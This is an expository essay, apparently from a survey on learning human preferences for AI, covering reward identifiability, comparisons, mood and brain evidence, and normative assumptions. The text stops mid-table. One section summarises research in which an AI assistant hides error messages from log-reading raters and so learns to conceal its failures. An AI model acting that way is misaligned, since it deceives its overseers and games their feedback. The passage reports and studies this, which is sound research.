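More often, AI developers show people two sequences of events and ask which is better. The usual model applies the softmax rule to the sequences' totals. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the discounted sums of the rewards in each, the person prefers the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(G_1-G_2)/\lambda\big)}$$

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons of this kind would identify. If people compare complete sequences, their answers determine every difference in total reward between sequences. Shaping can still change the reward without changing these answers, but only if it assigns the same number to every situation in which a sequence can start. If people can also compare fragments of any length, including a single step against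 no step, their answers determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment.

Comparisons can therefore show whether the ferry passenger enjoys rough water, which her bookings couldn't. Someone can describe a rough crossing and a smooth one and ask which she would rather have been on. Her answer depends on the difference between her rewards for the two, which changes by 4 if we add 3 to the reward for the rough crossing and subtract 1 from the reward for the smooth one. Similarly, if a noisy night is 5 worse than an otherwise identical quiet one, the woman will prefer the quiet night about 99 per cent of the time, at a scale of 1.

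This works only if the two sequences differ in whether the lorries come. If a company asks her to compare two routes home on the same noisy night, $k(w)$ is part of both totals and cancels, as it does when she drives. The company would learn nothing about the noise, however many such comparisons it collected. Comparisons among today's streets also wouldn't show what she would think of a street without traffic, unless somebody described one to her.

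The result also depends on people making mistakes in the way the softmax rule predicts. Someone who always picked the better sequence would reveal only how they rank the outcomes. The values in the first umbrella table are 10, 7, 6 and 2, and the ranking would be the same if a wet day with the umbrella were worth 3 instead of 6. But that change would make the person prefer a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes, worth 6 on average, to certain rain with the umbrella, whereas the original values make them indifferent. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between gambles would reveal the size of the differences even if people made no mistakes. They also warn that many patterns of mistakes other than softmax would not reveal it.

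### Judging the night or judging the decision

People may not judge sequences by their total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two short clips of a car. In one, the car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened so far, but most people would surely prefer the second.

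Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions were. Their model scores each step by its regret,

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of a situation to someone who always acts as well as possible, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there and acting as well as possible afterwards. A good decision has zero regret even if it turns out badly through bad luck, and a foolish lottery ticket has positive regret even if it wins.

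Under the regret model, adding $k(w)$ to the woman's rewards leaves every regret unchanged, because the lorries come or stay away whatever she does, so $V^*$ and $Q^*$ change by the same amount. If she compares two evenings on which she made equally good decisions, and lorries passed on only one of them, the model predicts that she will rate them equally however much she hates the noise. Her comparisons of her own evenings would then reveal no more about $k(w)$ than her behaviour does. Worse, a system that wrongly assumed she was judging total reward would treat her equal ratings as evidence that she doesn't mind the lorries.

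To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught people to play a game with a delivery van and then asked them to compare clips of the game. The regret model predicted the 1,812 answers from 50 people better than the totals did. But the game involved no luck, so the experiment can't show how people judge good decisions with unlucky results. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or how a question is asked can influence which they judge.

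A researcher who wants to know about the noise should therefore ask the woman which night she would rather have had. If asked "On which night did you manage better?", she may ignore the lorries. The researcher can also ask her to judge the city's decisions instead of her own. The city controls the lorries, so if she minds the noise enough, sending them past her house is a bad decision with positive regret. Her judgements then depend on $k(w)$ under either model.

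### Judges who see only part of what happened

Someone comparing two sequences may not see everything in them. In *When Your AI Deceives You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI assistant that installs software while a person judges its work from the log. The assistant can hide error messages, and a person who sees no error may assume nothing went wrong. A system trained on that person's ratings can therefore learn to hide its failures.

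Lang and colleagues model the person as forming a belief about what happened and rating its expected value. They then ask what a learner could work out if it knew exactly what the person would believe after each possible log. Two reward functions remain indistinguishable if the difference between their totals averages to zero, by the person's own beliefs, for every log that they could see. (Raising every total by the same amount also makes no difference, as with full information.)

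In one example, the learner can resolve the ambiguity. An assistant installs one program and may then install a second, but a successful second installation leaves no trace in the log, so the person can't tell it from stopping early. The learner can still work out the value of stopping early, because the person sees and rates the same events in other logs. It can then subtract that value from the rating of the unclear log to find the value of the silent success.

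In another example, the log shows the same success message whether or not the assistant had switched off error reporting. The person can't tell these two kinds of success apart, so their ratings reflect only an average of the two. A learner could fit every rating by giving a very high value to success with error reporting off and a correspondingly low value to ordinary success. It would then conclude that the assistant should suppress errors.

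The same problem arises with the lorries if the woman rates nights from a record that doesn't show when they came. Suppose she thinks they came on one night in four. Adding 3 to her reward for noisy nights and subtracting 1 from her reward for quiet ones then leaves all her ratings unchanged, just as it left the ferry passenger's bookings unchanged. Telling her which nights were noisy would remove the problem.

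In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) consider it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to whole sequences of events. They propose representing a person's beliefs as a list of features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. In an early experiment, people watching a video gave good ratings to a simulated hand that was only in front of the ball, because the hand appeared to have grasped it. A learning algorithm given information about their beliefs could attribute those ratings to grasping the ball.

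Lang and Forré prove that the missing values can be recovered if the person's beliefs vary enough between observations to cover every combination of features that can occur. If a woman believed that the local shops received deliveries on every noisy night and on no quiet ones, her ratings would show only how she felt about noise and deliveries together. Nobody has a list of the features people think in, so Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might supply a set broad enough to include them, though they haven't tested this.

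The same difficulty affects answers about places where the person has never lived. If the city asks the woman about a district with no traffic, she will rate the district she imagines. She may picture a silent street and forget that the bus she takes to work would no longer stop there. She could truthfully report what she wants and still be wrong about the district the city would build.

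## What evidence is there besides choices and answers?

The woman may misjudge a district she has never seen, but she knows what the lorries are like. On nights when they pass, her mood may drop, her brain activity may change and she may send her sister an angry message. These could all be evidence that she minds the noise, even though she makes no choice, real or imagined. Each is only as reliable as the assumption that links it to what she wants. Researchers have also inferred preferences from the state in which people leave their surroundings, but that method has the same gap as watching them act.

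### Happiness after events nobody chose

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, prove that choices alone never show which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data on people who never make mistakes. Someone who picks option $x$ from choice set $X$ has happiness $h(x \mid X)$. Her choice shows which option makes her happiest given that set. But as with the lorries, adding any number $k(X)$ to her happiness with every option in $X$ leaves her choice unchanged. Letting her choose between choice sets doesn't help if she cares about everything she could have ended up with, because the sets on offer then act as one larger set.

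One of their examples is about gossip. Some people would be happier to learn that a film star has checked into a drug clinic, and others would be sorry. Let $h(q)$ be someone's happiness when she thinks there is a probability $q$ that the story is true. If she decides whether to find out, she compares $h(q)$ with

$$q\,h(1) + (1-q)\,h(0)$$

Adding $cq$ to her happiness, for any number $c$, adds $cq$ to both sides of the comparison, so her reading habits can show how much she likes finding out but not whether she hopes the story is true.

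Kőszegi and Rabin would use choices where they can and fill the gap with measures of happiness. In the umbrella example, choices have already shown that the umbrella is worth 4 units of utility in rain. Suppose the person also rates their mood each day, and wet days without the umbrella average 0.4 points below wet days with it. One unit of utility then corresponds to 0.1 points of mood. If dry days without the umbrella average 0.4 points above wet days with it, the first table is right, because 10 is 4 more than 6. If they average 0.1 points below, the gardener's table is right, because 10 is 1 less than 11.

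This assumes that mood rises in step with utility, and that the person forgets the umbrella at random. If they tend to forget it on mornings when they are already upset, some of the 0.4 is not due to getting wet. For a similar reason, Kőszegi and Rabin warn against comparing people who made different choices, since differences between the people probably led to those choices. They prefer to compare everyone in one situation with everyone in another. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan made a similar comparison in 2002 and found that people likely to smoke were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes.

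Natural disasters suit this kind of comparison because nobody chooses them. In June 2013 Germany had its most severe flood for at least sixty years. Fernando, Kolb and Wunder (2025), in *Rising waters, falling well-being*, used satellite images to identify which municipalities in the east had flooded. They combined these with a survey in which the same people repeatedly rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. In the year after the flood, people in flooded municipalities reported life satisfaction 0.17 points (2.5 per cent) lower than if they had followed the same trend as people elsewhere in the east. The drop was larger for people on low incomes and people in remote areas. Satisfaction with health fell by 0.13 points, while satisfaction with household income hardly changed. By 2015 the effect on life satisfaction had faded.

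The 0.17 is an average over everyone in a flooded municipality, including any whose own homes stayed dry. *Valuing flood disasters using the life satisfaction approach* (Luechinger and Raschky, 2009) puts a money value on such losses, using floods in 16 European countries between 1973 and 1998. Its estimates were comparable to the price discounts found in housing markets. The match is encouraging because house prices reflect real choices, but it checks the method only on a harm that people can partly avoid by moving.

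The fading is harder to interpret. Residents whose life satisfaction had recovered by 2015 might still have given up a great deal for the flood never to have happened, but a government that relied on life satisfaction would conclude that the flood had stopped doing harm by then.

People can also want things that don't make them happier. In experiments, most people preferred getting $11 while a stranger got $25 to getting $10 each. But in a survey about settling disputes, people expected to be less satisfied when the other side got more. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that both results could be true of the same person. She might be happier with $10 each, but feel even worse about choosing it than about getting less than the stranger. An AI could then make her happier by choosing $10 each for her. But perhaps she wants the stranger to have the $25 and puts up with the envy. Her choices and her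 mood would be the same in either case, so the AI would still have to decide whether to give her what she wants or what makes her happy.

Learning about one person also takes a lot of data. Before the flood, the standard deviation of life satisfaction was about 1.7 points, ten times the effect of the flood, so one resident's answer would reveal almost nothing about that effect. The woman could rate her mood every morning. If her ratings also had a standard deviation of 1.7 points and the lorries lowered them by 0.17 points, she would need about 1,600 mornings, half of them after noisy nights, to get a standard error half the size of the effect. If the lorries lowered her ratings by a whole point, she would need only 46 mornings.

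Mood ratings can therefore provide evidence about $k(w)$ for events that people have lived through and noticed. The ratings can't show how someone would feel in a city without traffic until she has lived in one, and they will never show what she wants for the twenty-second century.

### Good and bad news in the brain

Researchers might be able to learn how someone feels about an event from brain activity, without relying on what the person says. A reward-prediction error is the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. Neuroscientists have found that these errors affect a signal in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain. Scanners can measure this signal through changes in blood oxygen. In *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, Bucher, Yan and colleagues propose inferring preferences and beliefs from this signal, as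 economists do from choices.

In theory, this would work for the lorries. Suppose the woman thinks they will come with probability $p$, and a quiet night is better for her by $D$. Each evening she learns which kind of night it will be. Her prediction errors are then

$$+pD \text{ for a quiet night}, \qquad -(1-p)D \text{ for a noisy one}$$

With $p$ at one in four and $D$ at 5, these are +1.25 and −3.75. The gap between them is $D$ whatever she believed beforehand. If she likes the noise, the signs reverse. Adding $k(w)$ to her rewards changes $D$, so it changes the signal too, although it never changed how she drove home. A researcher would still need to scan her while she wins something of known value, such as money, to learn how large a signal one unit of utility produces.

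A single error is much less informative. As Bucher and colleagues note, a large error may mean the person valued the reward highly, didn't expect it, or both.

To test whether preferences can be inferred from brain scans, Bucher and colleagues designed an experiment with a wheel of fortune that offered a prize of $25 or $50. Participants learned the make-up of the wheel gradually, so their chances of winning became clearer over time. At a random moment, the researchers asked what probability of winning $50 would be just as good as the current gamble. In a pilot with 55 people, which used only behaviour, these valuations closely followed the chance of winning when the prizes were the same, and were slightly pessimistic when the chance was unclear. In 2022 the brain scans were still under way, and the researchers planned to check whether preferences inferred from the scans matched those inferred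 from choices.

A match would be good evidence for the method with money prizes, where choices already reveal preferences. Using it for the lorries would assume that the signal responds to a night's sleep in the same way as to a win at the wheel. As with Jeffrey's ranking of news, the signal could also reflect what the lorries indicate, for example that the shops will be full in the morning. Köszegi and Rabin remark that smiles, dopamine levels and brain activity are often much easier to observe directly than choices, but a signal can be easy to observe without measuring what someone wants. For example, an ex-smoker's brain might register a cigarette as a pleasant surprise even if she hopes never to smoke again.

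### What people leave undisturbed

A robot that enters a room with an unbroken vase in the middle has some evidence that its owner likes the vase. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this thought into an algorithm. Alice has been using the room for some time and tells the robot to go to a purple door, but she forgets to mention the vase. The robot sees only the room as she left it. It asks how likely the room would be to look like this if Alice had a given set of preferences $\theta$, adding up all the ways she could have acted:

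$$P(\text{room now} \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts that end this way}} P(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

The algorithm starts with a guess at $\theta$ and predicts how a softmax chooser with those preferences would act. It then calculates how likely each possible past is, given that guess and the present state of the room. It adjusts $\theta$ as ordinary IRL would for each past, giving more weight to the more likely ones, and repeats these steps until it finds the preferences that best explain the state of the room. If Alice didn't care about the vase and had a 50% chance of knocking it over each time she crossed the room, the chance of finding it intact after ten crossings would be about one in a thousand.

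Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. The table compares it with a robot that follows its instructions literally and one that also avoids changing anything.

| What the robot should do | Instructions only | Avoid any change | Infer from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Walk around a vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
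| Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a toy train in batteries without being told to | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Walk around a vase Alice had no reason to go near | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided change broke the toy train at once to stop it moving. The robot that used the new method left the train alone and placed no value on its position, because Alice's preferences about its position would not help explain the state of the room. In the last test, the vase was so far from Alice's route that she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. The robot inferred that she hardly cared and walked through the vase. When Shah and colleagues let the robot consider that Alice might have started anywhere in the room, some possible routes went past the vase, and the robot avoided it.

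Jeon and colleagues treat the state in which people leave a room as an implicit choice, so it has the same gap as any other choice. Adding $k(w)$ to Alice's rewards doesn't change her actions, so it doesn't change the probability of any past in the formula or of the present state. A wet street outside her window, for example, is therefore no evidence that she likes rain.

Shah and colleagues mention a similar limitation. People want the air to contain oxygen, but the oxygen is there in spite of what they do, so the method would not infer this preference. Shah and colleagues thought this mattered little for household robots but might become important for more capable AI systems.

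One response is to assume that people like things roughly as they are. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which extended the algorithm to simulated robots with realistic physics, also tested a simple method based on this assumption. The method rewards any state that resembles the one it was shown, however that state came about. Given a single snapshot of a robot cheetah running backwards, it scored 12,443, compared with 5,730 for the full algorithm and 13,361 for training on the true reward. But only the full algorithm came close to copying a cheetah that balanced on one front leg.

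The simple method would keep the oxygen, and it would also keep the rain if someone switched it on during a wet week. Lindner and colleagues say that a learner must separate what people couldn't control from what they deliberately designed, but this only rules out some parts of the scene as evidence. The parts people control can also mislead. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, and a street reflects the decisions of many people who interfered with one another. A ring road that keeps lorries away from houses may show what a council wanted fifty years ago, but little about what the woman who lives there now wants.

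### Written records and language models

People write about things they can't control as readily as things they can. Baylis, Obradovich and colleagues (2018), in *Weather impacts expressed sentiment*, looked for positive and negative words in 3.5 billion Facebook and Twitter posts from the 75 largest American metropolitan areas. They compared the words with the weather, allowing for differences between cities, seasons and dates. Rain, humidity, cloud and very hot or cold days all worsened the tone of posts. The cloudiest days lowered the rate of positive posts on Facebook by 0.2 percentage points, from an average of 41 per cent. On Twitter the effects were only slightly smaller when the researchers left out posts containing weather words, so they did not come only from complaints about the weather.

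This is evidence about $k(w)$ for the weather itself, if cheerful words reflect what people want. But the words are only a rough guide to how much an event matters. The 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, which killed 14 people, reduced positive posts in the area by less than a 2014 earthquake did around San Francisco. Baylis and colleagues warn against using such comparisons to measure an event's overall impact. An average over tens of millions of people also reveals little about the gardener, who may post happily about the rain.

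Developers train language models on many kinds of text, including complaints about neighbours, memoirs of disasters and novels set in cities without cars. A researcher can describe the woman to a model and ask how she would answer a question about the lorries. If the description covers only her trips, it gives no direct evidence of her attitude to noise, so the model's prediction relies on what similar people have written and on the assumption that she resembles them in this respect too.

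Such predictions have looked very accurate in some tests and weak in others. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions in the role of each person. The model matched participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested similar "digital twins", built from people's earlier survey answers, in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2.

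These figures measure different things. If 80 per cent of residents dislike lorries, a model that predicts "dislikes them" for everyone will be right 80 per cent of the time without identifying any of the exceptions. A correlation across people measures whether the model can tell residents apart, which a system must do to decide whose house to send lorries past.

The errors also follow patterns. The twins' answers varied less than people's did, and were more accurate for educated, well-off and politically moderate people. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that language models expressed opinions especially unlike those of Americans who were over 65 or widowed. A city that relied on such a model might serve its older residents worst, and they would have no choice of routes that could reveal the problem.

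In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, though it tended to overestimate their size. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments whose results were still unpublished when its training data ended, which is good evidence that the model wasn't just remembering results. But an unpublished experiment can still be about a familiar subject, and a model that predicts people's answers will also reproduce any hypothetical bias in them.

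A harder test would be to ask people about living under an AI that sets the weather, keep their answers out of the training data, and compare those answers with a model's predictions. High accuracy would show that the model can predict what people say about such a life. Checking whether they would say the same after living that way for a year would require giving an AI control of their weather.

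## Can assumptions about human values close the gap?

People are unlikely to let an AI control the weather for a year to see whether they like the result. The AI's designers would therefore have to start from an assumption about what people value, such as that rain matters only because it makes people wet.

### Outcomes made of familiar features

One common assumption is that an outcome is worth the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight:

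$$U(o) = w_1\phi_1(o) + w_2\phi_2(o) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(o)$$

Here $\phi_i(o)$ is how much of feature $i$ the outcome has, and $w_i$ is how much the person cares about it.

In the umbrella example, suppose the two features that matter are carrying the umbrella and getting wet. In sun, taking the umbrella is worth 3 less than leaving it, so carrying has a weight of −3. In rain, taking it is worth 4 more despite the carrying, so getting wet must have a weight of −7. These weights also let us compare outcomes the person never chooses between. A rainy day with the umbrella differs from a sunny day without it only in the carrying, so it is worse by 3, and an AI that could control the weather should choose sun.

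To state the general rule, take every pair of options the person could choose between and write the differences in their features as the rows of a matrix $D$. With carrying in the first column and getting wet in the second, the choices in rain and in sun give

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let $F$ be the same matrix for all pairs of outcomes, including pairs that only the AI could choose between. Softmax choices reveal $Dw$, so they identify all utility differences if and only if

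$$\operatorname{rank} D = \operatorname{rank} F$$

The rank is the number of rows that aren't combinations of other rows. The condition therefore means that the AI's outcomes differ only in ways the person's options also differ. Here both ranks are 2.

A third feature, whether it rains, is the same for both options on any morning. Adding it gives $D$ a column of zeros, so the rank of $D$ stays at 2 while the rank of $F$ rises to 3. The new weight can therefore take any value. A weight of −1 gives the first umbrella table, and 4 gives the gardener's. The two-feature model was right for the first person, but it would give the gardener sun when she wants rain.

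We can sometimes repair this by learning why the new feature matters. Suppose the gardener likes rain only because it waters her garden, which she can also do with a hose. If she waters on half of all dry evenings, and her other choices show that she values the effort at -4, a watered garden must be worth 4 to her. An AI can then infer that she wants rain. If she also loves the smell of wet earth, her use of the hose won't show it. The model may also fail outside the range of her choices, since ten waterings in a day won't be worth 40.

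Rules can also prevent an observer from inferring the full size of a weight. Suppose a keener gardener values watering at 2 more than the effort it takes. She would water on 88 per cent of evenings, but a hosepipe rule limits her to 75 per cent. An observer who didn't know about the rule would infer a difference of 1.1, while one who did could infer only that the difference was at least 1.1. This example is adapted from *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023), which shows that such limits add to the ambiguity from shaping.

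For choices over time, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a rank condition that needs only one environment. Let the columns of $\Phi$ be the features of every combination of situation and action, and let the columns of $S$ generate all the shaping terms. If no rule limits the person, their softmax behaviour identifies the reward function exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi, S] = \operatorname{rank}\Phi + \operatorname{rank} S$$

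This means that no combination of features can be indistinguishable from shaping. A single feature that depends only on the lorries breaks the condition, because the number of lorries can be indistinguishable from shaping.

In the model of a firm with fluctuating productivity, Rolland and colleagues had 552 independent equations for 800 unknown values without the features. Adding three features gave them 803 independent equations for 803 unknowns. A fourth feature, for an owner who enjoys boom times, would add an unknown but no independent equation.

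Rolland and colleagues note that identification is easier with fewer features. So a model that leaves out more of what people care about is more likely to pass the test. Errors in the data can also make a model pass. If lorries happened to come slightly more often after evenings when the woman cleaned, she would appear to have some influence over them. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues require the matrix to pass by a margin that grows with the error in the estimated probabilities.

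Some values are also hard to express as features. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of helpfulness, which depends on what the person being helped is trying to do. Another is keeping a promise, which depends on what happened earlier. If an AI has promised a couple sun for their wedding, rain would break that promise, but features that describe only the day's weather can't capture this.

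### Values that depend on other values

The gardener's hose is an example of inferring one value from another. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that such inferences work widely. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He doesn't need to see the cousin run from one, because a scorpion threatens things almost everyone values, such as health.

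His formula for the value of an outcome $o$ has two parts:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The first, $r(o)$, is what the outcome is worth for its own sake. The second adds up its effects on other things the person values. In the simplest version, each effect comes to

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)\big]\big[V(x) - V(\text{not } x)\big]$$

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what $o$ would cause. Suppose the gardener's spending on plants and compost shows that a thriving garden is worth 10 more to her than a withered one, and she thinks a day's rain raises the chance of a thriving garden by 0.4. Rain is then worth 4 to her for its effect on the garden, minus 3 because she has to carry the umbrella. An AI could conclude that she prefers rain by 1, as in her table, without seeing her choose the weather.

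de Font-Reaulx thinks inverse reinforcement learning misses such connections because it records how much someone values an outcome but not why. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, a learner may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It then has no way to infer that she would also like to avoid flu by other means, or that the vaccine would be worth little to her if she were already immune.

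The formula doesn't determine $r(o)$. The person in the first umbrella table has no garden and finds a wet day with the umbrella 4 worse than a dry day without it. Carrying the umbrella accounts for 3 of this, and the other 1 is a dislike of grey days for their own sake. Adding any number to $r(\text{rain})$ leaves their choices unchanged, just as adding it to the rain row did. The existence value of a lake that someone never visits is also part of $r(o)$.

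How much this matters depends on the size of the other effects. An unprecedented catastrophe would have such bad effects on health, family and everything else that no plausible $r(o)$ could outweigh them. de Font-Reaulx finds this encouraging for the safety of very capable AI, and he seems right about catastrophes. But the known effects of ordinary rain or a lorry route may nearly cancel out, and then a small $r(o)$ determines the preference.

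The argument also relies on knowing what people believe. If the gardener wrongly thinks rain kills slugs, she may want rain even though it would bring more slugs. De Font-Reaulx raises a similar problem about someone who smokes because they think it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. People may have no beliefs at all about the effects of a new technology.

### Separating goals from mistakes

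So far we have assumed that we know how people turn their goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ together with a planner $p$, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly still has to find a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$.

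Their first result is that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function $R$, because $R$ can always be paired with a planner that ignores its input and produces the observed policy $\pi$. They also cite a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever an AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations of behavior that are absurd but very simple, so a preference for simple explanations would not rule them out. The table applies them to someone who always takes the umbrella in rain and leaves it in sun. It also includes the sensible explanation and its reverse.

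| Explanation | Rain, umbrella | Rain, none | Sun, umbrella | Sun, none | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 6 | 2 | 7 | 10 | Picks the best |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule |
| Wants to do whatever they do | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the best |
| Hates whatever they do | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the worst |
| Sensible, reversed | −6 | −2 | −7 | −10 | Picks the worst |

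All five predict the same behaviour. An AI that believed the last one would make it rain and hide the umbrella.

They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any explanation that fits produces the behaviour, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. We can build each of the three absurd explanations by adding a few lines to that program, such as "give 1 if this is what the program does and 0 otherwise", so all three are close to the shortest possible. The reversed explanation needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one.

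Counting running time as well as length doesn't help. Requiring the goals and the planner to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because we could use one absurd explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of human behavior is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods because they had thought about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals would have to include such details.

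They offer this part as a conjecture, and there is a good objection to it. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might use that person's actual goals. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, since they add lines to that program. The same construction works in physics, where we could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet physicists still find simplicity useful.

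The objection is weaker against the reversed explanation. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability and the two minus signs add 3 bits, the sensible explanation is only eight times as likely as its reverse.

### Why a rational person can still be hard to read

Not knowing a person's planner, meaning how she turns her preferences into choices, is a separate problem from never seeing her choose between certain events. Even if we knew that the woman always chose perfectly, we couldn't tell from her trips whether she minds the lorries. Giving her a button that stops them would then help. If we didn't know how she chooses, the button wouldn't be enough, because she might press it by mistake or because she always does the opposite of what she wants.

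The two problems make each other worse. To use her answers, moods or votes as evidence about the lorries, we need to know how her preferences produce them. Uncertainty about the planner also affects the feature weights. We got the weight of −7 for getting wet by assuming that the person takes the umbrella because it is better. If they always pick the worse option, the weight is +7.

### How small an assumption is enough?

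People often agree about when someone is making a mistake, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few small ones would let an AI work out the rest from data. A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that a short assumption can pick out a very complicated reward function, just as "the oldest person in the room" picks out someone without describing them.

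Sometimes everyone accepts an assumption about what people value. For example, Rawat and Rust point out that we can assume a tennis player wants to win, and then infer the player's beliefs from their serves.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) assumes that people may have false beliefs and give in to temptation. In one example, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The paper's model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because the doughnut shop may have been too tempting when they walked past it. In a related experiment, 120 people judged explanations of someone's route, and they also favoured explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This is good evidence that the model's assumptions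 match the ones people ordinarily make, though it can't show that those assumptions are correct.

How much we can learn also depends on which assumption we make. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that if we assume only that someone's average regret shrinks to zero as they learn, we can generally identify their favourite action in each situation and nothing more. We can learn far more by assuming softmax choice, but a person would have to know the precise value of every option to follow it exactly.

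Another approach is to learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that learning how simulated people plan could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, this required an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy by far more than learning the bias improved it.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the planner and train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The network did almost as well as possible on an earlier test with suboptimal behaviour, provided that people behaved the same way in training and in use. To apply this method to the lorries, someone would first have to find residents whose feelings about the noise were already known. If those feelings had no connection with how people drive, the network could do no better than predict the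 average feeling for every resident.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A learner would then discount hasty mistakes and give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. This makes the reversed explanation implausible, since someone who thought carefully would be unlikely to keep choosing what they liked least. But the gardener and the person in the first table both use their umbrellas sensibly, so this assumption can't distinguish them. To do that, a learner would need a normative assumption about rain itself or about some other evidence, such as how people feel when they hear the forecast.

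### When there is no complete ranking to find

Even good assumptions can't recover a preference that someone doesn't have. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people often lack a complete ranking of outcomes because they value things that are hard to weigh against each other. For example, someone may be choosing between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may not prefer either option to the other, yet not consider the two equally good. The paper calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people.

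Suppose another gardener is torn between her plants and her walks. In the first umbrella table, adding any number from 2 to 6 to the rain entries would represent her feelings equally well. A wet day with the umbrella is then worth between 8 and 12, and a dry day without it is worth 10. She has no preference between the two, though she clearly prefers having the umbrella when it rains. A learner that reports a single number for the value of rain will represent her preferences as more definite than they are.

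If she had to choose, she might pick the rainy day one time and the sunny day the next, which a softmax model would represent as near-indifference. Slightly improving one option can help distinguish indifference from a gap in her preferences. A free coffee on the sunny day should make her prefer it if she thought the two days equally good, but it may make no difference if she has a gap.

Some decision theorists think a rational person can't have gaps in her preferences, because others could exploit them. If she has no preference between sunny and rainy days, she might swap a sunny day for a rainy one, then swap the rainy day for a slightly shorter sunny one, and end up with something worse than she started with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replies that she can avoid this by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second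 swap, and her preferences could stay incomplete.

According to the same paper, people often form preferences when they need them, by judging each option against their values and deciding how to trade those values off. They are usually willing to do this for a limited task, so a single utility function may describe a driver's choice of route quite well. Choosing the weather for a whole region involves many more values, and most people have never had a reason to weigh them against one another.

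## How should an AI act while preferences remain unknown?

An AI that controls the weather has to act before people have worked out whether they want rain, because leaving the weather alone is also a choice. If it knows only a set of reward functions compatible with people's behavior, it can maximize the average reward across them, maximize the worst-case reward, minimize its largest possible regret, limit itself to what people could have done themselves, or ask. These rules often lead to the same action. When they don't, the AI's choice can depend on a guess that it could never correct by observing people.

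### Sun, rain or neither

Suppose an AI knows that someone's preferences match either the first umbrella table or the gardener's, so the number $k$ added to both rain entries is 0 or 5. The AI considers both equally likely. If the AI does nothing, it will rain tomorrow with probability one half. The person will make the right choice about the umbrella, and will answer a question truthfully, with a utility loss of $c$.

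| What the AI does | Value if $k=0$ | Value if $k=5$ | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
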